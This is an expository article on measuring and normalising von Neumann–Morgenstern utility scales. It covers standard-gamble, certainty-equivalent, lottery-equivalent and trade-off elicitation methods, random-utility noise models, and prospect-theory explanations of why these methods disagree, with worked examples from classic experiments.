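# Eliciting and normalising utility scales from human decision makers

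## What a utility scale measures and how its end points are set

A utility scale assigns a number to each outcome a person might face, such as a sum of money or a state of health, so that the numbers predict which gambles the person would take. This assignment is called a utility function. A gamble's expected utility is found by multiplying the number for each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adding the results, and the person prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Economists use such scales to study choices about money, health agencies use them to decide which treatments to pay for, and AI developers use similar scales to score a system's outputs.

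An investigator has to infer these numbers from what a person chooses or says. The investigator must also decide where the scale starts and how large its unit is, because nothing in the person's answers determines either.

### The four axioms

The mathematical basis is a theorem about preferences between lotteries, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability attached to each. The theorem makes four assumptions about the person choosing between lotteries.

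- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or finds them equally good.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. This excludes a person who would refuse any chance of C, however tiny, whatever stood on the other side.
- Independence: someone who prefers A to B also prefers a 30% chance of A to a 30% chance of B when the other 70% leads to the same thing in both cases. The shared part makes no difference.

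A person satisfies all four axioms if and only if they choose as if maximising the expected value of some function u. The theorem does not require them to calculate this value. If u describes a person's choices, then so does u′ = a·u + b for any a above 0 and any b, and these are the only functions that do.

The proof also shows how to measure utility. The worst outcome gets 0 and the best gets 1. By continuity, each outcome in between is exactly as good as some lottery that yields the best outcome with probability q and the worst otherwise, and q is that outcome's utility. Each outcome of a more complicated lottery can then be replaced with its matching best-or-worst lottery. By independence, the person is indifferent to the replacement. The result is one overall chance of getting the best outcome, which equals the expected utility of the original lottery. Preferring higher expected utility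 therefore means preferring a better chance of the best outcome.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote that they had practically defined utility as the thing whose expectation one may take. Economists then argued about what kind of quantity it was. Before 1947 most of them had treated utility as an index of order, in which the size of the numbers carries no information. In the new utility, the size of the numbers does carry information, but it is about gambles, and a person's taste for risk is one of the things that affect it. HET Website's *The Early Debates* describes as common but misleading the conclusion that the new utility measures preference itself.

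Of the axioms, people violate independence most conspicuously. Farquhar (1982), in *Utility Assessment Methods*, a review of about two dozen ways of measuring utility, reports an experiment by the psychologist Amos Tversky. Many people preferred $45 for certain to an even chance of $100, but preferred a 1-in-20 chance of $100 to a 1-in-10 chance of $45. If u($0) = 0, the first preference requires u($45) to be more than half of u($100) and the second requires it to be less than half, so no utility function fits both. When Tversky pointed out the conflict, most of these people were mildly embarrassed, but very few changed their choices.

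One reply is that the theory tells people how they ought to choose, even if they choose differently. The economist Jacob Marschak argued this in 1951, according to Moscati's history of the first utility experiments, *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*. The reply is somewhat persuasive when the aim is to help a person decide, but less so when the aim is to predict. It also does not help an investigator choose which of two conflicting answers to build the scale on.

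### Ways of asking

Most methods compare a simple gamble (outcome x with probability p, otherwise y) with a sure outcome w. The investigator fixes all but one of x, y, w and p, and asks the person to choose the remaining one so that the gamble and the sure outcome are equally good.

In a standard gamble, x is the best outcome, y is the worst, and the missing item is p. The person's answer is the probability equivalent of w. If the ends of the scale are 0 and 1, this answer already is the utility of w, with no further arithmetic, because the question copies the step in the proof that defines q. (Farquhar uses "standard gamble" more loosely, for any comparison of a gamble with a sure outcome. Health researchers usually mean the narrower thing.)

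If the investigator fixes the gamble and asks for w, the answer is the gamble's certainty equivalent. In Moscati's example, a person finds $600 for certain as good as a gamble that pays $1,000 with probability 0.6 and $500 with probability 0.4. If u($500) = 0 and u($1,000) = 1, then u($600) = 0.6. The gamble pays $800 on average, so this person gives up $200 in expected value to avoid the risk. For someone indifferent to risk, u($600) would be 0.2.

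The example also shows how a person's choices could contradict the theory. Suppose the same person finds $1,000 for certain as good as a 0.2 chance of $10,000 with $500 otherwise. Then 1 = 0.2 × u($10,000), which puts $10,000 at 5. (Scores can exceed 1 because $500 and $1,000 were chosen as markers only for convenience.) The two answers together imply a third. A 0.12 chance of $10,000, with $500 otherwise, has expected utility 0.12 × 5 = 0.6, so the person should find it exactly as good as $600. If not, the person is not maximising expected utility. The economist Milton Friedman and the statistician Leonard Savage proposed this kind of check in 1948.

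A certainty equivalent also depends on what the person starts with. Farquhar separates four situations: selling a gamble one owns, buying one, choosing either a gamble or money as a gift, and holding both but having to give one up. The certainty equivalent generally differs among them, so a question about "the value of the gamble" is incomplete unless it specifies who owns the gamble.

In direct rating, the person marks each outcome on a line, say from 0 for the worst to 100 for the best, without considering any gambles. This is quick, and most people find it easy, but the theorem does not imply that the marks will predict choices under risk. A rating may well express how much better one sure thing is than another, whereas an answer about gambles also reflects the person's attitude to risk.

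People can find it hard to name a point of indifference. An interviewer can instead offer a series of choices, raising or lowering p until the person's preference flips, or can settle for upper and lower bounds tight enough for the decision. The resulting scale often depends on the form of the gamble question.

### One patient, three scales

Take a patient with a chronic illness. Asked a standard gamble, the patient says that living with the illness for certain is as good as a 0.8 chance of full health with a 0.2 chance of immediate death. With death at 0 and full health at 1,

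u(illness) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8.

The patient must choose between two treatments. A drug has an even chance of curing the illness and otherwise changes nothing. An operation cures it with probability 0.88 and kills with probability 0.12. The drug's expected utility is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90 and the operation's is 0.88, so the patient should take the drug.

The table repeats the calculation on two other scales. The middle column multiplies every utility by 100. The right-hand column multiplies every utility by 200 and then subtracts 100, so death has a utility of −100.

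| | 0 to 1 | 0 to 100 | −100 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0 | 0 | −100 |
| Living with the illness | 0.8 | 80 | 60 |
| Full health | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Drug (expected utility) | 0.90 | 90 | 80 |
| Operation (expected utility) | 0.88 | 88 | 76 |

The drug wins in every column, and it always will. Replacing u by a·u + b turns every expected utility E into a·E + b, and with a above 0 this cannot change which of two is larger. Normalisation, the fixing of the zero and the unit, is therefore harmless as long as the numbers serve only to predict or guide one person's choices. (Adding or comparing the numbers of two different people is another matter and needs assumptions that the theorem does not supply.)

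Ratios between utilities change when the scale's zero point moves. Life with the illness seems to be worth 80% of full health on the first two scales, but 60% on the third. An outcome at 0.4 on the first scale looks half as good as the illness at 0.8, but on the third scale the two values are −20 and 60, and "half as good" has no meaning. Converting from 0–1 to 0–100 hides the problem because the zero point stays the same. Similarly, 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C, as converting them to 68 °F and 50 °F shows.

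Ratios of differences do stay the same. In all three columns, the step from illness to full health is a quarter of the step from death to illness. Utility is therefore an interval scale, and the spacing of its numbers has a testable meaning. Davidson, Siegel and Suppes (1955) stress this point in *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility*. If outcomes A, B, C and D score 0, 1, 2 and 3, the equal steps imply, for instance, that the person should find B for certain exactly as good as an even chance of A or C. An investigator who writes down the numbers without testing any such prediction has only assumed that the scale is an interval scale.

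The same patient shows why a ranking is not enough. This patient prefers full health to the illness and the illness to death. A second patient could have the same ranking but put the illness at 0.7. For the second patient, the drug is worth 0.85 and the operation 0.88, so the operation is the better choice. The first patient should choose the drug, which is better for anyone who puts the illness above 0.76. Neither a doctor nor a program that knew only the ranking could advise either patient, because choosing under uncertainty means weighing a likely small gain against an unlikely disaster, and a ranking does not show how much better one outcome is than another.

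### Poker dice at Harvard

Mosteller and Nogee (1951), the first to try the method with real money, found that a person does not always have one answer to give, contrary to what we have assumed so far. Their study, *An Experimental Measurement of Utility*, tested whether von Neumann and Morgenstern's numbers could be obtained from real people. Mosteller was a Harvard statistician who had taken up experimental psychology, and Nogee was a doctoral student there. They ran the experiment from February to May 1949 with ten Harvard undergraduates, one of whom did not finish, and five men of the Massachusetts National Guard.

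The experimenters gave each subject a dollar to gamble with at the start of a session. They showed a card with a hand of poker dice on it, such as 66431, and a sum of money. The subject could decline the bet and neither win nor lose anything, or he could roll five dice. If he beat the hand, he won the sum, which ranged from 2.5 cents to $5.07. If he failed, he lost 5 cents. The experimenters told the subjects the true odds for every hand.

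Mosteller and Nogee put the zero at "no money changes hands" and gave the loss of 5 cents a utility of −1. If p is the chance of losing, then a subject who finds the bet exactly as good as declining satisfies

0 = p × (−1) + (1 − p) × u(prize), so u(prize) = p / (1 − p).

The odds of beating each dice hand therefore fixed a utility, and the experimenters looked for the prize that had that utility. If the subject beats a hand one time in three, the prize that makes him indifferent between taking and refusing the bet has a utility of 2. For someone who valued money in strict proportion, that prize would be 10 cents. Seven hands gave seven points on each curve, with utilities from 0.5 to 101. The experimenters could instead have fixed the prize and varied the odds, which is equivalent in theory, but they reasoned that most people know money better than probabilities.

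Mosteller and Nogee still had to find the point at which a subject was indifferent between taking a bet and refusing it. This was difficult because a man offered the same bet on different occasions would sometimes take it and sometimes refuse. They used a method from the psychology of perception. In the 1920s, Louis Leon Thurstone had people repeatedly compare pairs of stimuli, such as two lights. Their answers varied, so he counted as brighter the light they picked more than half the time. Mosteller and Nogee likewise plotted, for each hand, the share of occasions on which the subject accepted the bet against the size of the prize, and took the prize at which the line crossed 50% as the indifference point. For one subject, B-I, facing the hand 55221, the line crossed 50% slightly above 10 cents, the fair prize.

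The curves they drew with this method bent the way economists expect for the students, who tended to avoid risk, and the opposite way for the Guardsmen, who tended to seek it. While Mosteller was still analysing the data, he told the student newspaper, The Harvard Crimson, that students refused bets at poor odds but Guardsmen took them once the prize interested them. The paper added that the man who had followed the odds most carefully won the least, which Mosteller attributed to the short run of play.

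The curves had gaps. The experimenters got only a short stretch of the curve for two students, because they felt they could not afford the prizes that might have tempted the students to try the long shots. Another subject hardly ever played against one particular hand, which he later said he felt was unlucky, though he accepted worse terms on harder hands. Mosteller and Nogee then used the curves to predict choices in a more complicated game with two hands at once, and judged the predictions "not so good as might be hoped, but their general direction is correct".

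Davidson and colleagues, who ran their own experiment at Stanford in 1954 to improve on Mosteller and Nogee's, had three objections to the earlier one. The design included no systematic check that the numbers formed an interval scale. Nearly every choice was between playing and not playing, so any pleasure or distaste a man took in gambling itself affected his utility curve. And the calculation assumed that the subjects perceived the odds as they were given on the card. The last objection seems the most damaging, because the data fit another interpretation equally well. As Mosteller and Nogee themselves saw, one could assume instead that the men valued money in strict proportion to its amount, and use the same bets to work out how they distorted the odds.

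### Treating inconsistency as noise

Farquhar lists the main options for an investigator whose data contradict each other. The investigator can show the person the conflict and invite them to reconsider, discard answers until the rest agree, fit the curve that comes closest to all the answers, or build the inconsistency into the model. The random utility model is an example of the last option. In this model, the person has a fixed utility function, but a random error is added to the expected utility of each option at each choice, and the person picks the option with the larger total.

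To get a formula one needs a distribution for the error. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, use the conventional choice, the Gumbel distribution, which is close to the normal bell curve with slightly heavier tails. Write EU(A) and EU(B) for the expected utilities of two options. The probability that the person chooses A is then

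P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[EU(A) − EU(B)] / σ)).

This is the logistic or Bradley–Terry formula, and σ is the noise scale. The person almost always picks the better option when σ is close to 0 and chooses nearly at random when σ is very large. When the two expected utilities are equal, the formula gives a probability of one half for any σ, so Mosteller and Nogee's 50% rule is a special case.

For the patient with the drug at 0.90 and the operation at 0.88, the chance of choosing the drug is 60% when the noise scale σ is 0.05 and 88% when σ is 0.01. Chen and Liu cite a finding that people who face the same risky choice twice choose the same option about 75–85% of the time. For a single pair of options, a repeat rate of 80% means choosing the preferred option about 89% of the time. Under the formula, this happens when the gap in expected utility is about twice σ.

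The size of the noise, σ, depends on how the scale is normalised. On the 0–100 scale the gap between drug and operation is 2 instead of 0.02, so σ must be 5 instead of 0.05 to give the same 60%. Choices reveal only the ratio of utility to noise, so the analyst can either fix the ends at 0 and 1 and estimate σ, or fix the bottom at 0 and σ at 1, which puts the top at 1 divided by the σ estimated the first way. With σ fixed at 1, a steady chooser gets a longer scale than an erratic one, even if both want the same things equally strongly.

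This model uses the inconsistency in a person's choices to estimate how far apart the options are in utility. If a person choosing between sure outcomes were perfectly consistent, their choices would reveal only the order of their preferences. If they pick A over B 60% of the time and A over C 95% of the time, their choices also show that C is further below A than B is. Developers use the same formula to turn people's comparisons of a language model's answers into numerical scores. But the distances are right only if the noise is equally large in every comparison, and some researchers have preferred to let it vary from one decision to the next.

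Khaw, Li and Woodford (2017), in *Risk Aversion as a Perceptual Bias*, point out that no utility function by itself fits subject B-I's choices. If he maximised expected utility, he would refuse every prize below his indifference point and accept every prize above it, but his acceptance rate rose gradually with the size of the prize. They also doubt that a curved utility function explains why people refuse small bets at slightly better than fair odds. They calculate that an expected-utility maximiser who, at every level of wealth, refused an even chance of losing 5 cents or winning 5.5 cents would also have to refuse an even chance of losing 84 cents or winning any amount, however large.

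*Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Khaw, Li and Woodford, 2020) proposes an alternative in which the error arises at the start of the process, when a person perceives the amounts. People judge the size of a number about as imprecisely as they judge how many dots are on a screen, with errors that grow in proportion to the number. A sensible person who is unsure of an amount shifts their estimate towards what is typical, so large amounts seem smaller than they are and small ones seem larger. The prize in a gamble is usually larger than the sure sum it is compared with, so the gap between them seems smaller than it is, and the gamble has to be better than fair before it looks fair. A person could therefore produce B-I's line without disliking risk at all.

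The two accounts make different predictions. If the error comes last, how erratic a person's choices are need not be related to how cautious the person is. If it comes first, more erratic people should also be more cautious. Khaw and colleagues report that subjects whose choices were more random were also more averse to small risks, and a separate group replicated the result. In other experiments, people appeared more risk-averse when they had to keep something else in mind. This is decent evidence that the error comes first in bets of a few dollars judged by feel, but it is little evidence about a patient who thinks for a week about an operation. Where the error does come first, the 50% point is itself biased, and repeating the question only gives a more precise estimate of the biased value. Khaw and colleagues therefore offer each gamble many times in random order and fit their model to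 the full distribution of answers, without treating the middle answer as the person's true preference.

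## Two gamble questions that disagree, and a method that avoids the conflict

The two most common gamble questions produce different utility scales, and random scatter in a person's answers does not explain the difference. The certainty question elicits a certainty equivalent, and the probability question, or standard gamble, elicits a probability equivalent. If people maximised expected utility, both would give the same curve. In most experiments, people look more cautious on the probability question, so it gives higher utilities to outcomes between the two ends of the scale.

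### The same people asked both ways

*Sources of Indeterminacy in von Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Functions* (Hershey, Kunreuther and Schoemaker, 1981) gave an early sign of the conflict when it sorted 28 published utility curves by the type of question used to elicit them. Of the 17 curves from certainty questions, 13 showed caution about results above a target and 16 showed risk-seeking about results below it. The 11 curves from probability questions mostly showed the opposite pattern, with 8 showing risk-seeking above the target and 9 showing caution below it. The curves came from different studies of different people, so the form of the question may not have caused the difference. Later experiments on gains found more caution in answers to probability questions, the reverse of the pattern in these curves.

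To isolate the effect of the question's form, researchers have to ask the same person both versions. Hershey and Schoemaker (1985), in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, did this in two stages. Suppose a person says in the first stage that $40 for certain is as good as an even chance of $100 or nothing. In the second stage, the experimenters fix the $40 and ask what chance of $100, with nothing otherwise, would be as good. A consistent person answers one half, because they have already matched that gamble to $40. People can pass this test whatever utility they assign to $40, and even if they misjudge the odds, as long as they misjudge them in the same way both times.

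Hershey and Schoemaker ran four experiments, covering gains and losses and varying whether the certainty question or the probability question came first. They found serious inconsistencies in all four. The size of the inconsistencies depended strongly on whether the question concerned gains or losses and on how cautious the person had been in the first stage.

A later experiment on health gives an idea of the size of the disagreement. Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2005), in *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk*, paid 65 economics students in Murcia to attend five sessions at least a week apart. In the first session, the students considered living for 24 years with moderate pain, some anxiety and some trouble walking. The median student found this as good as a 0.68 chance of 24 years in full health with immediate death otherwise. In the second session,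 the experimenters offered each student the gamble they had named and asked how many years in the poor state would be as good. The consistent answer is 24, but the median was 27, so the gamble had become more attractive. If utility is proportional to the number of years, the poor state has a utility of 0.68 by the probability question and about 0.60 by the certainty question. The experimenters repeated the comparison with 13 and 38 years and with a worse state of health, and the gap was in the same direction each time.

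### Why misjudged odds cannot explain the gap

The leading explanation draws on prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky proposed in 1979 and revised in 1992 to describe how people actually choose. It departs from expected utility in three ways. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, such as what they already have. They treat stated probabilities as larger or smaller than they are (probability weighting), and they give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size (loss aversion).

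Kahneman and Tversky described probability weighting with the formula

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

where w(p) is the weight that a person gives to a probability p. When γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. Their median estimate for gains was 0.61, which turns a 5% chance into a weight of 13%, a 50% chance into 42% and a 95% chance into 79%. People with these weights overrate long shots and underrate likely events, and the crossover lies somewhere between 30% and 40%. For loss aversion, the median estimate was that a loss counts 2.25 times as much as an equal gain.

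Probability weighting on its own does not produce Hershey and Schoemaker's gap. Suppose a person values money in proportion to its amount but gives an even chance a weight of 0.42. This person answers $42 to the certainty question about an even chance of $100 or nothing. When the probability question offers a sure $42, the person chooses the chance of $100 that has a weight of 0.42, which is again one half, and so passes the consistency test. An investigator who ignores the weighting will put u($42) at 0.5 instead of the correct 0.42 with both questions.

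The same algebra works for any utility function and any weights. If C is the certainty equivalent of a chance p of the best outcome, and the worst outcome has utility 0, then u(C) = w(p) × u(best). The later answer q must satisfy w(q) × u(best) = u(C), so w(q) = w(p) and q = p.

Loss aversion does produce the gap if the reference point moves from one question to the other. Suppose now that the person weights probabilities correctly, values money in strict proportion and counts losses double. The investigator fixes a sure $50 and asks for the matching chance of $100, with nothing otherwise. If the person comes to think of the $50 as already theirs, the gamble offers a gain of $50 with probability p and a loss of $50 with probability 1 − p. The two are in balance when

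p × 50 = 2 × (1 − p) × 50, so p = 2/3.

The investigator, who knows nothing of the reference point, records u($50) = 0.67.

In the certainty question, the gamble is fixed and the sure amount varies, so the person has no particular sum to think of as theirs. If they measure every outcome from the worst one, $0, nothing counts as a loss. They then judge $50 to be worth the same as an even chance of $100 or $0, and the investigator records u($50) = 0.5. The answers also disagree when the probability question comes first. A person who said that a two-thirds chance of $100 was worth the same as a sure $50 would later value that chance at $67.

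The distortion also bends the utility curve. For a sure amount of s dollars, the same person's probability equivalent is 2s/(100 + s), which gives utilities of 0.40, 0.67 and 0.86 for $25, $50 and $75. The true values are 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. The investigator would conclude that the person values each extra dollar less than the one before, when the curvature comes only from a dislike of losses.

Hershey and Schoemaker proposed this shift of the reference point and judged it a complete and simple explanation of their results. It applies to losses too. Someone who takes a sure loss of $50 as the reference point sees a gamble between losing $100 and losing nothing as a chance to end up $50 worse or $50 better, and loss aversion makes them wary of it. The researchers also considered other explanations. Random error could bias the curves, but not in the observed pattern. Anchoring on an earlier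 number, paying more attention to probabilities than to amounts, strategic answers, regret and attachment to what one owns would each produce some bias, but none could explain the whole pattern.

### Paying for the answers

An explanation fitted to existing results needs to be tested on new ones. Sprenger (2010) did this in *An Endowment Effect for Risk* with 136 students in San Diego, of whom 70 answered probability questions and 66 answered certainty questions. Each student worked down lists of choices between a fixed Option A and an Option B that improved row by row. In a probability list, Option A might be $10 for certain, while the chance of $30 in Option B rose from zero to 100%. In a certainty list, Option A might be an even chance of $30 or nothing, while the sure amount in Option B rose from zero to $30. The instructions never mentioned owning or trading anything, and each student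 received the outcome of one randomly chosen decision.

The median answers to the certainty questions were close to those of someone indifferent to risk, while the median answers to the probability questions were clearly cautious. The odds of a cautious answer were three to four times higher for the probability questions. Sprenger's estimate of loss aversion from the probability answers implies that losses weighed a little more than twice as much as gains, close to the 1992 figure. This seems to be the cleanest evidence for a moving reference point, because the stakes were real and the wording gave students little reason to feel they owned Option A.

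Sprenger assumes that students took whatever stayed fixed as their reference point, which in the certainty lists was the gamble itself rather than its worst outcome. In the model he uses, someone who expects a gamble and then considers a sure amount is indifferent to risk however loss averse they are, so either reference point leads to the same answer to the certainty question. But his explanation depends heavily on the assumption about what people focus on. A stricter version of the same model, in which people's expectations match what they will choose, predicts no gap. For about half of the students, Sprenger also stapled miniature banknotes showing Option A to the page to try to strengthen their attachment to it, but this had virtually no effect.

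*Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, a re-examination of the 1992 theory, concludes that the vast majority of subjects saw through a loss frame and judged gambles by the net payment. It finds more support for a theory with probability weighting and no loss aversion. If people do not feel an explicitly described loss as a loss, it is odd that they would feel one when an experimenter merely mentions a sure $10. But a theory with weighting alone implies that matched certainty and probability questions agree. They do not, so its defenders need another explanation for the gap.

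### Curves that depend on the probability used

Probability weighting makes a single method contradict itself. Suppose an investigator questions the earlier person, who values money in strict proportion and has the 1992 weights, to find the sum whose utility is 0.25 when $0 scores 0 and $100 scores 1. The investigator can ask for the certainty equivalent of a 25% chance of $100. The person gives that chance a weight of 0.29 and answers $29. The investigator can instead use even chances twice. The person values an even chance of $100 at $42, and then an even chance of $42 at about $18. The two procedures therefore assign a utility of 0.25 to different sums, $29 and $18. The true answer is $25, so the first procedure makes the person look risk-seeking and the second makes them look risk-averse.

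McCord and de Neufville (1986), in *Lottery Equivalents*, objected to standard methods on these grounds. They also objected to chaining, or building each question from the previous answer, because any bias in the first answer passes into the second and may grow. In the example, the second even gamble pays $42 only because the person undervalued the first. Finally, they objected that standard methods change the range of outcomes and the reference point from question to question.

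Their remedy was to compare a gamble with another gamble instead of with a sure thing. To find u($50), the investigator fixes a 0.5 chance of $50, with nothing otherwise, and asks what chance r of $100, with nothing otherwise, would be as good. With u($0) = 0 and u($100) = 1, the answer implies

r × 1 = 0.5 × u($50), so u($50) = 2r.

Someone who answers 0.25 has a utility of 0.5 for $50. Neither option is certain. Every question uses the same two end points, so no question depends on an earlier answer.

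The lottery equivalent still uses numerical probabilities, so it can be badly wrong if people distort them as the 1992 formula implies. The person with those weights would answer about 0.13, which puts u($50) at 0.26 instead of 0.5. The method is therefore a good measure only if most of the distortion comes from the presence of a sure thing rather than from probabilities in general. McCord and de Neufville's experiment could not settle this, because it had only nine subjects and used imaginary money.

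Andreoni and Sprenger (2010), in *Uncertainty Equivalents*, revived the idea with 76 students in San Diego. For a gamble that paid a smaller prize with probability p and a larger one otherwise, they asked what chance q of the larger prize, with nothing otherwise, would be equally good. Under expected utility, q falls in a straight line as p rises. Under the 1992 weights, the line should bend downwards increasingly steeply as p approaches 1. The students' answers stayed close to a straight line until p reached about 0.95. There, about 40% of the students departed from expected utility, in the opposite direction from the one the weights predict. The answers of 38% of the students implied that they preferred the smaller prize for certain to a gamble that would pay at least that much and possibly more.

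Andreoni and Sprenger take this as evidence that many people simply like certainty. Sprenger's experiment with 136 students included similar questions and produced the same general shape, but not the sharp break at the end. The finding that expected utility works well for pairs of risky options therefore looks better supported than the finding about what happens near certainty.

The Murcia students also answered lottery-equivalent questions. Three of their five tasks compared a sure outcome with a gamble, and two compared one gamble with another. The table gives the median answers for 24 years in the milder of the two health states. The utilities follow from the medians, assuming that utility is proportional to the number of years, with death at 0 and full health at 1.

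| What the student had to state | Median answer | Utility of the health state |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy years in the gamble that match the sure outcome | 28 years | 0.79 |
| Chance of full health that matches the sure outcome | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Years in the poor state that match the gamble | 27 years | 0.60 |
| Chance of full health that matches a 0.35 chance of the poor state | 0.17 | 0.49 |
| Healthy years, at a 0.35 chance, that match a 0.35 chance of the poor state | 11 years | 0.46 |

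The two lottery equivalents give nearly the same value, and Bleichrodt and colleagues found no significant difference between them under these assumptions. The three tasks with a sure outcome all give higher values, which differ from one another. Depending on the task it used, an agency deciding whether to pay for a treatment could find that the same students put the state just below the middle of the scale or four fifths of the way up.

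Bleichrodt and colleagues then tested which theory could best reconcile the numbers from the five methods, comparing them in ten pairs. When utility was assumed to be proportional to years of life, six to nine pairs differed significantly under expected utility, depending on the health state and the number of years. Under prospect theory, with its parameters fitted to the data, one to four pairs did. This comparison favours prospect theory, because the fitted version had four adjustable parameters to reconcile five numbers, while this version of expected utility had none. When the researchers used the 1992 estimates without any fitting, four to seven pairs still differed. This was disappointing because Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory*, had used the same estimates to remove the gap between certainty and probability questions in another experiment.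 The students in Murcia seem to have distorted small probabilities less than the 1992 formula implies.

### Equal steps in utility

Correcting answers requires an estimate of how much each person distorts probabilities. *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities are Distorted or Unknown* (Wakker and Deneffe, 1996) presents a trade-off method that doesn't need this estimate. Every question offers two gambles that depend on the same event with the same probability, so the probability cancels out of the calculation.

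Their experiment on life duration shows how it works. A patient has one of two diseases, and nobody can tell which. The common operation gives 5 years of life if it is disease 1 and 6 years if it is disease 2. A new operation gives only 2 years if it is disease 1 but more years if it is disease 2. The investigator asks how many years the new operation would have to give under disease 2 to be exactly as good as the common one. Call the answer x₁, and let p be the probability of disease 2. The person's indifference means that

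(1 − p) × u(2) + p × u(x₁) = (1 − p) × u(5) + p × u(6).

Moving the terms for each disease to the same side gives

p × [u(x₁) − u(6)] = (1 − p) × [u(5) − u(2)].

The left-hand side is the patient's gain from the new operation under disease 2, and the right-hand side is their loss from it under disease 1.

This equation on its own settles nothing, since p and u are both unknown. So the investigator asks again, replacing the 6 years in the common operation with x₁ and leaving the 5 and the 2 as they were. The person names a new number of years, x₂, and the same rearrangement gives

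p × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] = (1 − p) × [u(5) − u(2)].

The right-hand sides of the two rearranged equations are identical, so the left-hand sides must be equal:

p × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] = p × [u(x₁) − u(6)].

As long as p is above zero, it cancels:

u(x₂) − u(x₁) = u(x₁) − u(6).

The step from 6 years to x₁ is therefore worth as much as the step from x₁ to x₂. The investigator repeats this for x₃, x₄ and so on as needed, and each answer adds another equal step in utility.

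The investigator normalises the scale last, giving the starting point 0 and the final answer 1, and the outcome after j of n steps scores j/n. With four steps, the five outcomes score 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. In the standard gamble the investigator chooses both end outcomes first and looks for utilities between them, whereas here the utilities are known from the start and the person supplies the outcomes with those utilities.

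Since p cancels, nobody has to know it. The method still works if the person distorts p, or is told only that one disease is "probably" the right diagnosis. The derivation also holds if weights s and t replace p and 1 − p, even if they do not add up to 1, as long as they stay the same from one question to the next.

In the 1992 version of prospect theory, the weight of an event depends on whether it brings the better or the worse outcome of the gamble. The weights therefore stay the same only if the two reference outcomes (here 2 and 5 years) lie both below or both above the range to be measured. The outcomes must also be all gains or all losses. Loss aversion could still affect the answers if people took the common operation as their reference point and compared the operations disease by disease. But each question would then contain the same loss, from 5 years to 2, so the extra weight on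 that loss would make every step longer in years while leaving the steps equal in utility.

### Years of life and sums of money

Wakker and Deneffe put the diseases question to 54 people: 15 doctoral students in economics, 15 psychology undergraduates and 24 medical residents. They did not give participants the probability of either disease, saying only that about 66% of older people with the same symptoms had disease 1 and that the figure was probably lower for the young. After four trade-off questions, each person answered certainty questions over the range set by their trade-off answers, and 20 people also answered probability questions. Wakker and Deneffe had to discard 13 people, most of them because they preferred fewer years to more at some point, left questions blank or could find no number of years large enough for the last step.

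The remaining 41 people gave average answers of 11.3, 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5 years. Starting from 6 years, the steps were 5.3, 5.7, 6.1 and 8.4 years long. Each step adds the same utility, so later years were worth somewhat less to these people than earlier ones.

If the participants had maximised expected utility, the certainty questions would have given the same points. The point halfway up the scale was 15.2 years instead of 17.0, which implies more caution. The probability questions gave much larger differences. The outcomes that should have had probability equivalents of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 averaged 0.54, 0.70 and 0.88. Of the 20 people who answered these questions, 14 were above the predicted value on all three and nobody was at or below it on all three.

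In the money experiment, 14 finance researchers in Mannheim and 28 economics students in Maastricht imagined investing abroad before an election. The common investment paid 80,000 if one candidate won and 100,000 if the other did, in marks for the researchers and guilders for the students. The new investment paid only 10,000 if the first candidate won, and participants had to say what it should pay if the second one did. The students asked for much more than the researchers, with fourth answers averaging about 1.13 million guilders against 709,000 marks. When Wakker and Deneffe expressed each answer as a share of the distance from the person's starting point to their last answer, the difference between the groups disappeared.

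The table compares the two experiments on this common basis. For someone with a straight utility curve who maximised expected utility, the first two rows would be 50% and the last 0.50.

| | Life duration | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Trade-off method: share of the range at which utility reaches one half | 45.8% | 47.5% |
| Certainty question: share of the range at which utility reaches one half | 39.2% | 46.2% |
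| Probability question: utility of the trade-off method's halfway point | 0.70 | 0.56 |

For money, the certainty questions and the trade-off method gave results that did not differ significantly, while the probability questions again made people look too cautious. Either of the older methods would suggest that people's utility curves bend more for years of life than for money, but the trade-off method gives the two curves nearly the same shape. Wakker and Deneffe therefore argue that people's extra caution about life comes from how they treat risk rather than how they value additional years.

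They attribute part of this caution to the special attraction of a sure thing, which both older questions offer. They suggest that the probability question gives the most extreme results because people pay more attention to whatever they have to state, so someone who must name a probability thinks harder about the risk. Researchers have used similar effects to explain preference reversals, in which a person chooses one gamble but puts a higher price on another. Hershey and Schoemaker's moving reference point would explain the extreme results equally well, and the experiment does not show which explanation is right.

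The evidence that the curves have the same shape is weaker than the evidence that the methods disagree. With 41 people in one group and 36 in the other, a real difference could fail to reach significance. All the stakes were imaginary, and everyone answered the trade-off questions first. Wakker and Deneffe also report that 16 of 81 people added the same amount at every step, apparently as a shortcut. This produces a straight curve whatever the person's preferences. If people did this for both years and money, it would make the two curves look more alike than they are. The certainty questions had a similar weakness, since 20 people answered them by working out the average payoff.

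### The price of a chain

Wakker and Deneffe concede that their questions are harder than the older ones, because the person has to compare two gambles instead of a gamble and a sure thing. Subjects found this difficult at first. The method also takes one more question to find the same number of utilities, because the older methods get the probability without asking a question about it. Wakker and Deneffe expect people to improve with practice, since each question keeps the same two reference outcomes and only asks how much more one would need in one event to make up for a fixed loss in the other. This is plausible, but they don't support it with a measurement.

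A more serious problem is that each question depends on the previous answer, which McCord and de Neufville had warned against. If a person names too large a number for x₁, every later question starts from the wrong place. If the errors are independent and equal in size, the typical error in the ninth answer is three times that in the first, because the accumulated error grows with the square root of the number of answers. Averaging over many people may not remove the problem, since Hershey and Schoemaker had shown that random errors carried from one answer to the next can systematically bias the curve.

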